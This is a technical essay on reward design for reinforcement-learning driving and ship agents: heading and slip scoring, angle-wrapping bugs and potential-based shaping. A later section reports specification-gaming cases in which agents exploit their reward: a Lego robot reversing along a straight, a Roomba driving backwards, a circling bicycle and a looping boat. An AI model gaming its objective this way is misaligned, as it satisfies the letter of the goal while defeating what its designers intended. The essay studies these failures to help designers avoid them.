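In another test, Cai and colleagues found that the trained agent could drive a new track without slip references. It needed only a path to follow, which is much easier to supply than a human example of drifting through every corner. The slip reference therefore worked mainly as a training aid, like reward shaping, although it was not potential-based.

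*Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* argues that Cai's method "closely resembles imitation learning" because its reward leads the agent to copy an expert's control actions. The formula only partly supports this, because it scores where the car is and how it slides, but not how the human steered or used the throttle. The agent had to work out the controls itself, and it could exceed the human's speed. The method still depends on an expert, who has to drive each training track before the agent can learn from it.

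The same paper therefore replaces the expert driver with a planner that uses a model of the car, tyres and track to compute the fastest drift. The planner allows up to 30 degrees of sideslip and assumes a slippery road. The agent receives the planned path and sideslip as its reference. The accuracy of the tyre model limits the accuracy of this reference.

An agent may not need a drift reference if its reward directly measures what the drift is meant to achieve. Ilie and colleagues point out that Czechmanowski and colleagues' model car began to drift without a drift term in its reward, because drifting was the fastest way around the track.

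## Heading errors past ninety degrees

Ordinary lane keeping produces heading errors of a few degrees, but a car that spins can end up facing backwards, and an untrained agent can turn round by accident. The reward then has to score errors of up to 180 degrees, where formulas that suit small errors can behave strangely.

### Why the score turns negative

If the heading score never turns negative, as in the drifting reward of Yu and colleagues, a car can drive the wrong way without a penalty for its heading. *Robust Path Following on Rivers Using Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the same gap in its reward for a simulated cargo ship:

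R = 0.6 × e^(−0.1 × offset in metres) + 0.4 × e^(−10 × course error in radians)

The ship also loses 20 if it enters water that is too shallow. A ship that followed the path exactly but in the wrong direction would earn, by calculation, 0.6 per step, 60 per cent of the maximum. The agent had little chance to discover this, because every training run started within 5 degrees of the path's direction. On a simulated bend of nearly 180 degrees on the Rhine at Düsseldorf, it stayed within 4.4 m of the path, while a conventional rudder controller strayed by up to 26.3 m. So a heading score that is never negative can be good enough for an agent that rarely ends up facing the wrong way.

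*2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (2023) builds on this reward but fixes the course score at −10 for errors of 90 degrees or more. The stated purpose is to prevent the ship from turning round and following the path the wrong way. Position, course and a penalty for rudder changes each count for a third of the total reward. With the rudder held steady, a ship on the path receives 0.67 per step when travelling in the right direction and −3 when travelling in the wrong one.

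When the total reward per step is negative, an agent may prefer to crash and end the drive early. In the documentation of highway-env, a simulator for simple driving tasks, the Farama Foundation gives this as its reason for forbidding negative rewards in the ordinary tasks. The ship's training run ends if it strays more than 400 m from the path, so a ship facing backwards could stop losing 3 points per step either by turning round or by going past that limit. Turning round gives a higher reward, since the reward then becomes positive, but the agent has to discover that. These incentives are inferred from the reward formula, and the paper reports no ship that left on purpose.

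### Four ways to score an angle

Cai and colleagues mirrored their exponential score past 90 degrees and made it negative, so the score at 150 degrees is minus the score at 30. In *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning*, Zhao and colleagues replaced this function with a Gaussian curve, scaled and shifted to fall from 1 to almost −1. The comparison below also includes the cosine, which is common in racing rewards, and Vergara's linear score. In the formulas, x is the absolute heading error in degrees.

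- Mirrored exponential: e^(−0.1x) below 90°, then −e^(−0.1(180 − x))
- Shifted Gaussian: 2e^(−x²/3200) − 1
- Cosine: cos x
- Linear: 1 − x ÷ 20 up to 20°, then 0

| Heading error | Mirrored exponential | Shifted Gaussian | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.050 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.0025 | −0.35 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 89° | 0.00014 | −0.83 | 0.02 | 0 |
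| 91° | −0.00014 | −0.85 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 150° | −0.050 | −0.998 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | −0.9999 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from the linear score, each function falls by 2 between facing forwards and facing backwards. They differ in where the fall happens, and so in how much a car gains at each stage of turning back:

| Turn | Mirrored exponential | Shifted Gaussian | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
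| 180° to 150° | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 150° to 120° | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 120° to 60° | 0.005 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60° to 30° | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 30° to 0° | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 1 |

The mirrored exponential strongly rewards a car facing straight back for starting to turn, but barely rewards it for continuing, because the function stays within 0.05 of zero from 30 to 150 degrees. The Gaussian has the opposite weakness, in that it barely rewards starting the turn. The cosine rewards progress throughout the turn and is exactly flat only at 0 and 180 degrees.

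The cosine hardly penalises small errors, and the Gaussian penalises them only slightly more. A steady heading error of 2.3 degrees, the average of the 20 m weave, reduces the Gaussian by only 0.3 per cent but the mirrored exponential by about a fifth. A designer who wants both straight driving and recovery from spins may need to add a separate term for small errors.

A cosine also causes trouble when it multiplies a position score. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) starts by multiplying a small unmanned vessel's score for closeness to the path by its speed along the desired course. At a course error of 90 degrees the product is zero however far away the vessel is, which the paper calls undesirable, so it adds 1 to the factors. If the speed factor is a fraction of top speed, a vessel going straight backwards at full speed then has a factor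 of 1 − 1 = 0, which moves the point where position makes no difference from 90 to 180 degrees. Rewards that add their terms, as both drifting rewards do, avoid this problem.

### The jump and the flat stretch

At 90 degrees, the mirrored exponential switches from a small positive number to an equally small negative one. If k is the constant in the exponent, which Cai and colleagues set to 0.1 per degree, the jump is

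2 × e^(−90k)

There is no jump at 180 degrees. The score reaches −1 from either side, so a car that spins through 180 degrees sees it fall to −1 and rise again. The constant determines which of the two faults is worse:

| Constant k | Score halves every | Jump at 90° | Range within 0.05 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69° | 0.81 | none |
| 0.03 | 23° | 0.13 | none |
| 0.05 | 14° | 0.02 | 60° to 120° |
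| 0.1 (published) | 6.9° | 0.00025 | 30° to 150° |

At the published setting the jump is negligible and the flat stretch covers two-thirds of all possible headings. Someone who lowered the constant to make the reward more tolerant of large errors would bring the jump back. A designer could remove it by subtracting the mirror-image exponential at every angle, instead of switching at 90 degrees:

score = (e^(−kx) − e^(−k(180 − x))) ÷ (1 − e^(−180k))

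This function passes through zero at 90 degrees for any constant k and still runs from 1 to −1. With k = 0.01, it is close to a straight line.

To see what a jump or a flat stretch does in training, it helps to know how these agents learn. Both drifting agents use soft actor-critic, in which one network, the critic, estimates the return that will follow an action. A second network, the actor, shifts towards actions with higher estimates. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, training moves each of the critic's estimates towards

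target = reward now + γ × estimated return from the next step

The critic is normally a continuous function of its inputs, so it can only approximate a jump as a steep slope. It tends to overestimate the value of headings just past the jump and underestimate the value of those just before it. The actor follows the slope of this estimate, so it can get a misleading gradient on either side. With k = 0.01, a car on the drifting reward at 10 m/s would lose 325 points per step by crossing 90 degrees, compared with 0.1 under the published constant. Perfect driving earns 1,000. Even a large jump may matter little to a car that crosses it once during a spin. The effect is greater if the car stays near 90 degrees, where a slight change in the measured angle switches the reward back and forth.

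On a flat stretch, as beyond Vergara's 20-degree limit, the immediate reward does not show which way to turn. The agent has to rely on the critic's estimate for the next step, which is useful only after the critic has learned what happens closer to the path. Each update carries this information back by one step. A car that turns 6 degrees per step needs 20 steps to get from 150 to 30 degrees, and the heading score adds only 4 points out of 100 over that turn. Errors in the critic's estimates could easily be larger than this early in training, so the heading term does little to guide the car, although changes in position still can.

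*COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a similar point about offset, favoring an exponential over a Gaussian because the Gaussian flattens out far from the path, while the exponential still rewards a vessel for slightly improving a very bad position. But in the published drifting rewards, the Gaussian is steeper than the exponential for heading errors between 30 and 120 degrees because it is much wider. It takes 47 degrees to fall halfway from 1 to −1, while the exponential halves every 6.9 degrees.

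### When 2 degrees becomes 358

The mirrored exponential contains a more dangerous fault if the program forgets to wrap angles. In the earlier example of wrapping, a true error of 2 degrees came out as 358. Since 358 is more than 90, the formula uses its negative branch:

−e^(−0.1 × (180 − 358)) = −e^17.8 ≈ −54 million

The mirrored branch assumes that the error never exceeds 180 degrees. Beyond that limit the exponent turns positive and the penalty grows without bound. The other functions are much less sensitive to the same mistake:

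| Function | Correct score at 2° | Score at an unwrapped 358° |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored exponential | 0.82 | −54 million |
| Ship's course score with the −10 jump | 0.84 | −10 |
| Shifted Gaussian | 0.998 | −1 |
| Linear | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0.999 | 0.999 |

At 10 m/s and a weight of 40, the mirrored exponential would give a car driving almost perfectly a reward of about −21.5 billion. The critic is trained to minimise the squared gap between its estimate and the target, so one such step would overwhelm everything else the network had learned. The problem would recur regularly, because a closed circuit that does not cross itself passes through every compass direction.

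The documentation for Cai and colleagues' released code covers how to run the trained models and where to find the recorded reference drives, but it does not mention angle wrapping. Their agent lapped an unfamiliar track at nearly human speed. It could hardly have learned to do that from rewards in the negative billions, so the training program almost certainly wrapped its angles or did something equivalent. Anyone who writes a new program from the published formula needs to add the wrapping.

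It is easy to miss one of the places where an angle needs wrapping. *2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* writes out the wrapping for the directions of current, wind and waves, for the course error that the network receives, and for the course error in the reward of a separate route-planning agent. The printed reward for the path-following agent, the one with the −10 penalty, has no wrapping symbol. This is probably an omission in the notation, but a programmer who copied the formula literally could penalise a well-aligned ship as if it had turned round.

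The parking task in highway-env avoids the need for wrapping by comparing the cosine and sine of the car's heading with those of the target heading. If the task squares the differences and weights them equally, the penalty for a heading error Δ is

(cos ψ − cos ψ₀)² + (sin ψ − sin ψ₀)² = 2 − 2 cos Δ

where ψ is the car's heading and ψ₀ is the target. That is a cosine reward in another form.

### The replacement from 2026

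Zhao and colleagues wanted a reward that falls slowly for small errors and quickly for large ones, so that the agent could explore around its reference. The reference is a computed drift that includes a planned speed. Their reward at each step is

R = 20 × e^(−offset² ÷ 8) + 40 × heading score + 20 × slip score + 40 × e^(−speed error² ÷ 5)

Both angle scores use the shifted Gaussian. A perfect step scores 120, and the total is halved below 5 m/s. The published equation does not multiply the sum by speed, although the paper describes it as speed-weighted.

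The heading score changes sign at about 47 degrees, where the Gaussian has fallen to a half. A car at 60 degrees therefore loses points for its heading, whereas the cosine would still give it half the full score. The paper also describes the function as designed to handle wrap-around near 180 degrees. If the program wraps the error, the score is almost exactly −1 on both sides of 180, so there is no jump. The function does not correct an unwrapped error, but it limits the effect on the reward to 80 points per step.

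The flat region near 180 degrees matters more for a car that has turned round. By calculation, a car that drives the wrong way along the line, with no slip or speed error, earns

20 − 40 + 20 + 40 = 40

The wrong-way car receives a third of the maximum under Zhao's reward, compared with a fifth of what correct driving received at the same speed under Cai's. The share is higher because Zhao's reward also includes a term for matching the planned speed, whichever way the car is going. If the car turns to 150 degrees and everything else stays the same, its reward rises only from 40.00 to 40.07.

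A termination rule is meant to prevent this. In the paper's description of the training set-up, a drive ends when the car deviates by 180 degrees from the reference heading, which the paper calls a U-turn. Since the wrong-way reward is positive, ending the drive discourages turning round. But a wrapped error equals 180 degrees only for an instant, and the car could go from 178 to −178 between two steps, so the program would have to detect the crossing or use a lower threshold. With a literal limit of 180 degrees, a car could also keep driving at 170 degrees and earn a reward of about 40 per step. The paper's later list of stopping conditions includes only the endpoint, a collision and a step limit, so it is unclear whether the U-turn rule applied in the experiments.

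Large rewards at the end of a drive give the agent another reason to go the right way. With t as the time in seconds and T as the planned lap time, they are

- crash or rollover: −100,000 × e^(−0.05t)
- reaching the end: 100,000 × e^(−0.2(t − T))

The crash penalty is about 61,000 after ten seconds but only 5,000 after a minute. Finishing 4 seconds behind the plan gives a reward of about 45,000. (The paper's example gives 225,000 because it uses 500,000 instead of the 100,000 in its list of settings.) With the discount factor of 0.995, endless perfect driving is worth 24,000 and endless wrong-way driving 8,000. An agent that has learned to finish a lap therefore has little to gain from turning round, but one that has never finished a lap can learn only from the step rewards and the crash penalty. The end rewards include no separate penalty for a U-turn.

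### What the lap times can show

Zhao and colleagues tested their agent in CARLA on a kart track and two longer circuits. They compared it with Cai's controller and with a professional driver using a simulator steering wheel.

| Track | Planned lap | 2026 agent, best / average | 2020 agent, best / average | Human, best / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lkarting | 33.1 s | 37.2 / 45.4 s | 47.6 / 51.2 s | 51.3 / 54.2 s |
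| Willow Springs | 155 s | 181.1 / 197.5 s | 193.1 / 197.7 s | 202.9 / 210.0 s |
| Nelson Ledges | 142 s | 158.8 / 169.2 s | 171.1 / 174.5 s | 180.2 / 196.5 s |

The new agent had the fastest lap on all three tracks, beating the best laps of Cai's agent by 6 to 22 per cent. Their average lap times were closer, and level at Willow Springs. The paper's text gives the Lkarting average as 55.4 seconds, but the 45.4 in its table fits better with its claim of a lead of about 10 per cent. The speeds for Nelson Ledges are also puzzling. Cai's agent averaged 24.4 m/s and the new one 22.1 m/s, yet Cai's agent reportedly had the slower average lap, which would mean it drove about 14 per cent farther.

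The new heading function is only one of several possible reasons for the improvement, because the researchers did not test the new agent with the old function. The new agent also had a computed drift to follow, rewards for finishing quickly and a filter that smoothed its steering more at high speed. It trained in stages, starting on a straight, moving to hairpins after 100 drives and to a full circuit after 200. An ordinary soft actor-critic agent without these stages was still getting negative total rewards after 350 drives, which the researchers attribute to the collision penalties. Agents that followed the centre line instead of the computed drift were slower on all three tracks.

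The lap times are even weaker evidence about headings past 90 degrees. The largest heading error in the published results is 22.4 degrees, by the human driver, and neither agent exceeded 14 degrees. At such angles the two functions differ mainly in how strictly they score small errors. Testing the rest of each curve would require starting cars sideways or backwards and counting how many recover, much as Ilie and colleagues did with spins and slides.

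## Slip angle as something to match, reward or punish

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Speed Cornering Control and Real-Vehicle Deployment for Autonomous Electric Vehicles*, trained a car to drift through tight corners, with a reward that grows as the rear tyres slip further sideways. In the same year, Subosits and colleagues trained their simulated racing driver with a reward that shrinks when the rear tyres slip too far. Designers want a large slip angle in a drift, but on a racing lap or an ordinary road it usually means that the car is close to losing control.

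### Past the peak

The Pacejka formula, a standard tyre model, describes how a tyre's sideways force rises with its slip angle, peaks near the limit of friction and falls as the tyre begins to slide. Its basic form is

Force = peak force × sin(C × arctan(B × slip angle))

With C = 1.5 and B = 12.4 per radian, values chosen here to put the peak at 8 degrees, it gives:

| Tyre slip angle | Share of peak force |
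|---|---|
| 2° | 58% |
| 4° | 88% |
| 8° | 100% |
| 15° | 94% |
| 30° | 85% |

The peak matters most at the rear. If the tail steps out slightly while the rear tyres are below the peak, their slip grows, which increases their force and pushes the tail back into line. Past the peak, more slip means less force, so the slide tends to grow until the driver corrects it.

Friction also limits a tyre's combined sideways and driving or braking force, so accelerating or braking leaves less grip for cornering. Ilie and colleagues explain how drivers use this to drift. Throttle uses up grip at the driven rear tyres and makes the car rotate more, while steering against the turn reduces slip at the front and makes the car rotate less. The driver has to keep balancing the two.

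The front and rear tyres can therefore slip by very different amounts in the same slide. Suppose a car drifts round a left-hand bend of 20 m radius at 10 m/s with 30 degrees of sideslip, and its axles are 1.3 m in front of and behind its centre. Because the car is rotating, the rear tyres slip by 33 degrees. The front tyres would slip by 27 degrees if they pointed straight ahead, but steering them 22 degrees against the turn reduces this to 5 degrees. A penalty on front tyre slip would therefore be small during this drift, while a penalty on rear tyre slip or sideslip would be large.

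### A bonus for sliding

The cornering controller's reward has penalties for straying from a planned path and speed, a penalty for abrupt control, a reward for finishing quickly, and this bonus:

Slip bonus = k × (1 − e^(−c × sideslip))

Both constants are positive. The sideslip is measured at the rear axle, because a car turning slowly with full grip already has some sideslip at its centre. The rear wheels don't steer, so the sideslip at their axle is also their tyre slip angle.

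The bonus rises quickly, then levels off. The paper leaves the constants as symbols, but if c were 0.05 per degree, a 20-degree slide would receive 63 per cent of the maximum bonus and a 60-degree slide 95 per cent. The printed formula doesn't take the absolute value of the slip angle, so it rewards slides in only one direction. In a bend the other way, a slide at −20 degrees would receive a penalty of 1.7 times the maximum bonus, and one at −60 degrees a penalty of 19 times the maximum. Anyone who reuses the formula needs to add the absolute value.

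Zhao and colleagues tested the controller on a full-size rear-wheel-drive electric car in a U-turn with a centre-line radius of 11 m. Under the trained network alone, the car hit the track boundary after 101 of the turn's 180 degrees, probably because the real tyres behaved differently from the simulated ones. Under a model predictive controller alone, it slid too far and stopped after 142 degrees. When the network supplied the main commands and the predictive controller corrected them, the car finished the turn in 4.81 seconds. Its sideslip peaked at 63.7 degrees and stayed near 55 degrees for almost two seconds.

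This shows that a car can hold a very large slide under control, but not that sliding saved time, because the researchers did not time a car that kept its grip. The half-circle is 34.6 m long, so the drifting car averaged about 7.2 m/s. With the friction measured at the test site, the paper's formula for cornering speed gives a limit of 9.6 m/s on that line. The comparison is rough, since the timed stretch may include some road on either side of the bend. The agent receives the bonus for sliding whether or not the slide helps, and the paper reports no agent trained without it. The researchers justify the bonus by saying that, in their experience, it guided the agent towards better solutions during training.

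On the real car, the same system also has a safety rule that cuts the drive torque and brakes moderately if sideslip passes a threshold. The reward has no such threshold, and a larger slide always earns a little more.

### A charge for the excess

Subosits and colleagues wanted their simulated driver to spare its tyres, because a racing driver who wears them out loses time over a whole stint. They left ordinary tyre slip unpunished and charged only for the excess:

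Slip penalty = 1.5 × speed × (front excess + rear excess)

The excess is how far an axle's tyre slip angle is above a threshold. This threshold is slightly above the angle of maximum cornering force, so the agent can use all the available grip without a penalty. Multiplying the excess by speed makes the penalty roughly proportional to the work done by sliding friction, which is used as a proxy for tyre wear.

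The penalty is steep compared with the main reward, which is one point per metre of progress. The agent acts ten times a second, so a car moving along the track earns 0.1 times its speed per step. If the formula uses radians and metres per second, a total excess of 3.8 degrees cancels the progress reward at any speed. For the 30-degree drift above, with a threshold of 9 degrees, the penalty would be about six times the progress reward, so this agent has no reason to drift for long.

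It was nevertheless faster than a professional driver with every version of the car:

| Car | Professional's best lap | Agent's best lap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.38 s | 96.63 s |
| Less front grip | 99.06 s | 97.46 s |
| Less rear grip | 99.13 s | 96.90 s |
| More grip at both ends | 96.82 s | 95.76 s |

The professional was slowest in the car with less rear grip, which slides most easily, but the agent was only 0.27 seconds slower in that car than in the standard one. The agent made frequent steering corrections to keep the car straight. These laps show that an agent trained with a thresholded slip penalty can drive very fast. They don't show whether the penalty made it faster or slower, because there was no agent trained without the penalty for comparison.

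GT Sophy's original reward penalised slip for another reason. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, included the term to help the agent learn, since slipping tyres make a car harder to control. For each tyre, the penalty is

min(slip ratio, 1) × slip angle

The slip ratio compares how fast a wheel turns with how fast it travels, so it is high when the wheel spins or locks. The penalty has no threshold, but it multiplies slip ratio by slip angle, so a tyre that slips sideways while rolling freely incurs none. The penalty is therefore small in ordinary cornering and much larger in a slide with the rear wheels spinning.

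Wurman and colleagues left the slip penalty out on the very fast Sarthe circuit, and GT Sophy still beat its human opponent's time there by 1.8 seconds. Later published rewards for related agents also omit it. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) lists penalties for abrupt and inconsistent steering instead, as does the later GT Sophy reward in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. A slip penalty therefore seems optional for fast racing, at least in this game.

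*Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (2020) gives a third reason. Its simulator did not model how sideways and lengthwise slip interact, so the reward penalised the agent for entering states where the simulator was wrong. The penalty applies when the rear tyres' force, including driving force, reaches 95 per cent of its maximum. But force falls again past the peak. In the example curve above, a tyre slipping by 15 degrees produces 94 per cent of its peak force, so with no driving force it would avoid the penalty while sliding. A limit on the slip angle itself would prevent this.

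### A target for the slide

Zhou and colleagues neither pay for sliding as such nor forbid it. Their small car, with a motor for each wheel, follows a path that comes with a desired sideslip. The main terms at each step are

R = −2.4 × (position error)² − 0.5 × (direction error)² − 0.15 × (curvature error)² − 1.6 × (sideslip error)²

The reward penalizes too little sliding as much as too much. If the target slip angle is 50 degrees, a car that grips perfectly loses 1.22 points per step, as much as a car 71 cm off the path, which is twice this car's wheelbase. Gripping is therefore a poor option even if it gives better tracking.

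A separate term limits slip at the front wheels:

−0.005 × [(left wheel's forward speed − its surface speed)² + (same for the right wheel)²]

This term penalises lengthwise slip rather than slip angle, to save the front tyres' grip for steering while the car slides. Its weight is small, so the agent can briefly break the limit when it needs the wheels to turn the car. When the simulated car reversed its drift in a figure of eight, its front wheels ran at 1.0 and 5.2 m/s while the car travelled at about 1.8 m/s. The calculated penalty is 0.06 points, the same as for missing the sideslip target by 11 degrees.

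In simulation the car held slides of 45 to 55 degrees. The real car drove the same paths without further training, and the typical position error rose from 14 to 22 cm on the figure of eight and from 8 to 23 cm on a track of varying curvature.

A target slip angle gives the designer more control than a bonus for sliding, but someone has to choose the target. Cai and colleagues took theirs from a human driver and found that the agent no longer needed it once trained. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* describes a bonus for entering a high-sideslip state, but its formula only rewards matching a planned sideslip, so sliding further than planned reduces the reward.

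### Where the car points and where it goes

A heading term can undo what a slip term is meant to achieve, as in Cai's reward. A car that slides at 30 degrees while moving exactly along the road has a heading error of 30 degrees. A cosine of the heading error reduces its score by 13 per cent, and Cai's exponential reduces it by 95 per cent. If the car instead points exactly along the road while sliding 30 degrees towards the edge, both heading terms give the full score, although at 10 m/s the car would move from the middle of a 3.5 m lane to the line in 0.35 seconds.

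Scoring the course, which is the car's direction of travel, fixes both cases, but it also gives a perfect score to a car spinning out of control down the middle of the road. The reward therefore also needs the sideslip, to measure how the car is sliding.

The designs in this section handle direction differently:

| Design | Direction in the reward | Direction given to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | None | Heading |
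| Subosits and colleagues | None, but pays for progress | Course |
| Wurman and colleagues | None, but pays for progress | Heading, plus velocity |
| Zhou and colleagues | "Direction error" | Heading error, plus sideslip |

Three of the four avoid the conflict by leaving direction out of the reward. Two of these reward progress, which already depends on the car's course.

Zhou's "direction error" could refer to the car's heading (where it points) or its course (where it moves). The agent's inputs include a heading error, but the reference path also includes a direction of motion. If the reward compared heading with the path, a car moving along the path with a 50-degree slip target would do best by sliding at 38 degrees, where the two squared penalties balance. If the reward compared course with the path, the car could meet both targets exactly.

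The choice also affects measurements. The agent in the 2024 cornering controller receives the car's speed along the road, which the printed formula calculates from forward speed and heading alone. Because the formula ignores sideways motion, it would give only a third of the true speed for a car travelling straight along a road at a slip angle of 55 degrees.

### Stability or escape

Most modern cars have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to stop a slide before it develops. The safety argument for punishing slip is similar. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, attribute more than 18,852 fatal accidents in the United States between 2011 and 2020 to oversteer, in which the rear tyres lose grip and the car rotates too far. Few drivers can correct such a slide, so a car that never enters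 one is safer. A learned controller should also stay below the slip angle at which tyre force peaks because tyre models are least reliable beyond it.

But stability control cannot reliably rescue a car that is already sliding, because it does not steer. Once a slide has begun, the safest way out may involve more sliding. Ilie and colleagues describe an earlier project in which a real car made a drift U-turn, which had to be computed in advance, to avoid a head-on collision in conditions where automatic emergency braking and steering fail.

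Lee and Kong's own task combines both dangers. A simulated car enters a slippery three-lane road at 70 km/h, a moving plate kicks its rear wheels sideways, and up to two obstacles stand 30 to 70 m ahead. Their reward includes a sideslip term at a weight of 0.2:

Sideslip score = 2 × 0.5^(sideslip ÷ 20°) − 1

The score is 1 with no slide, 0 at a slip angle of 20 degrees and −0.29 at 30 degrees. An agent that slides at 30 degrees for two seconds, or 40 steps, would lose about 10 points compared with not sliding. A collision subtracts 50 points and regaining grip adds 50, so the agent should accept that slide if doing so avoids a crash.

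The rule for ending a drive is less forgiving. If sideslip exceeds 37 degrees, the drive ends with a reward of −50, the same as for a collision, so a 40-degree slide that avoids an obstacle is penalized as heavily as hitting it. The researchers chose 37 degrees because it is the front wheels' maximum steering angle, and on a slippery road a car sliding at a larger angle may well be out of control. But Zhao's car, on a surface with more grip, stayed under control at 55 degrees.

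The trained agent regained control and avoided the obstacles in 81.8 per cent of 500 test drives. A standard soft actor-critic agent did so in 19.0 per cent, so the learning method, which also drew on human demonstrations, mattered a lot. The result still shows that an agent can learn evasive driving under a moderate slip penalty.

Ilie and colleagues removed the running penalty on sideslip. Their recovery reward gives 100 points for regaining control and deducts 50 for leaving the lane and 1 for each second that passes. Sideslip counts only at the end, when it must be below about 4 degrees.

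On a real one-tenth-scale car, their agent recovered in all 30 runs from an easy slide, 28 of 29 from a harder one and 15 of 30 from the hardest. The conventional steering controller recovered in 21, 4 and 0 of 30. In simulation, an agent trained only to race, with no slip penalty, recovered from 95 of 294 starting states, and one trained only on recovery did so from 94. Practice at sliding evidently transfers to emergencies, and a heavy slip penalty could prevent an agent from getting that practice. This is an inference, because the researchers did not train a racing agent with such a penalty for comparison.

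Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that drifting could help autonomous cars keep control in bad conditions or avoid collisions. They built their drifting agent around the energy that tyres absorb, which is close to the quantity that Subosits, a co-author of both papers, had penalised as tyre wear. Hoshino, Li and colleagues (2024) train the agent to maximise its probability of staying safe, with no reference path and no hand-designed reward or penalty for slip. Because this reward reflects only whether the car stayed safe, they had to add physical knowledge to the learning method to make training efficient.

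## Circling, reversing and waiting for reward

An agent rewarded for position, heading and slip can keep a fair score while it drives in circles, moves back and forth or stands still. Researchers have encountered this problem since the 1990s with a simulated bicycle, a toy robot and simulated cars.

### A robot that backed away from the bend

*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes a small Lego robot trained with the Sarsa learning algorithm. The robot's odd solution to path following appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of agents that satisfied their objective as written but not as intended. The list cites Vamplew himself as the source.

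The robot could move forward, turn left or turn right, and it earned reward for staying on the path. It learned to reverse along a straight section, by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the path forward around a curve. It had no reverse action, so each turn presumably ran one wheel backwards.

If every moment on the path earns the same reward, a robot on a straight gains no extra reward by going on to the bend. Any chance of losing the path in the bend makes going forward the worse choice. The reward depended on the robot's position, and the designer had assumed that the robot would also move along the path.

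The same list includes a hobbyist who rewarded a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalized it for triggering its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers at the back.

### The bicycle that circled

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Balancing needed very little reward design. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), a Danish article by Randløv (1998), describes an agent that received a penalty when the bicycle fell and nothing otherwise. It learned to balance after about 500 falls on average.

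Riding a bicycle to a goal was harder, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for heading toward it. In their account of the first experiments, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent earned extra reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed away. The bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 m radius around its starting point.

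Suppose a bicycle earns one point for every metre it moves closer to a goal 1 km away and loses none for moving away. On a circle of 30 m radius, it gets about 60 m closer and then 60 m farther away, so each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the ride. The circling bicycle passes that total on its 17th lap, after about 3 km. Discounting can make the straight ride worth more, because it earns its points sooner. In that case, an agent that circles has not yet learned to ride straight.

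Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Every ordinary step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent can gain 1 each time it repeats the pair, and it can do this forever.

The boat race in *Specification Gaming Examples* has the same structure. The agent circled and kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing.

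### Paying for a change in score

Deducting 3 for every step back fixes Klassen's example. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 4, so the pair loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

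F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a drive of n steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

On a loop, the last state is the same as the first. Without discounting the two terms cancel, and the loop earns nothing. With discounting they leave −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀), which looks like a gain if the potential is negative. But the loop also delays everything that follows. An endless drive from s₀ collects −Φ(s₀) in shaping altogether, provided the potential stays bounded. If the car loops first, it collects

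−(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀) + γⁿ × [−Φ(s₀)] = −Φ(s₀)

The total is the same with or without the loop. Klassen's slides give the proof for actions in general. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

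Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the result another way. A learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial Q-values already include the potentials. The shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the initial estimates and leaves the learner's objective unchanged.

Potential-based shaping cannot make an agent prefer the lane centre. With a potential equal to minus the offset in metres and a discount factor of 0.99, a car that starts 1 m off and returns to the centre in one step earns a shaping reward of 1, then nothing. A car that stays 1 m off forever earns −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 per step, and the discounted sum is also 1. A designer who wants the car in the centre for its own sake has to include that preference in the main reward, where it can conflict with other aims.

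### When the drive stops

The guarantee also depends on how a drive ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains if the drive stops after n steps. The agent's actions determine where the drive stops, so this term can change the best policy.

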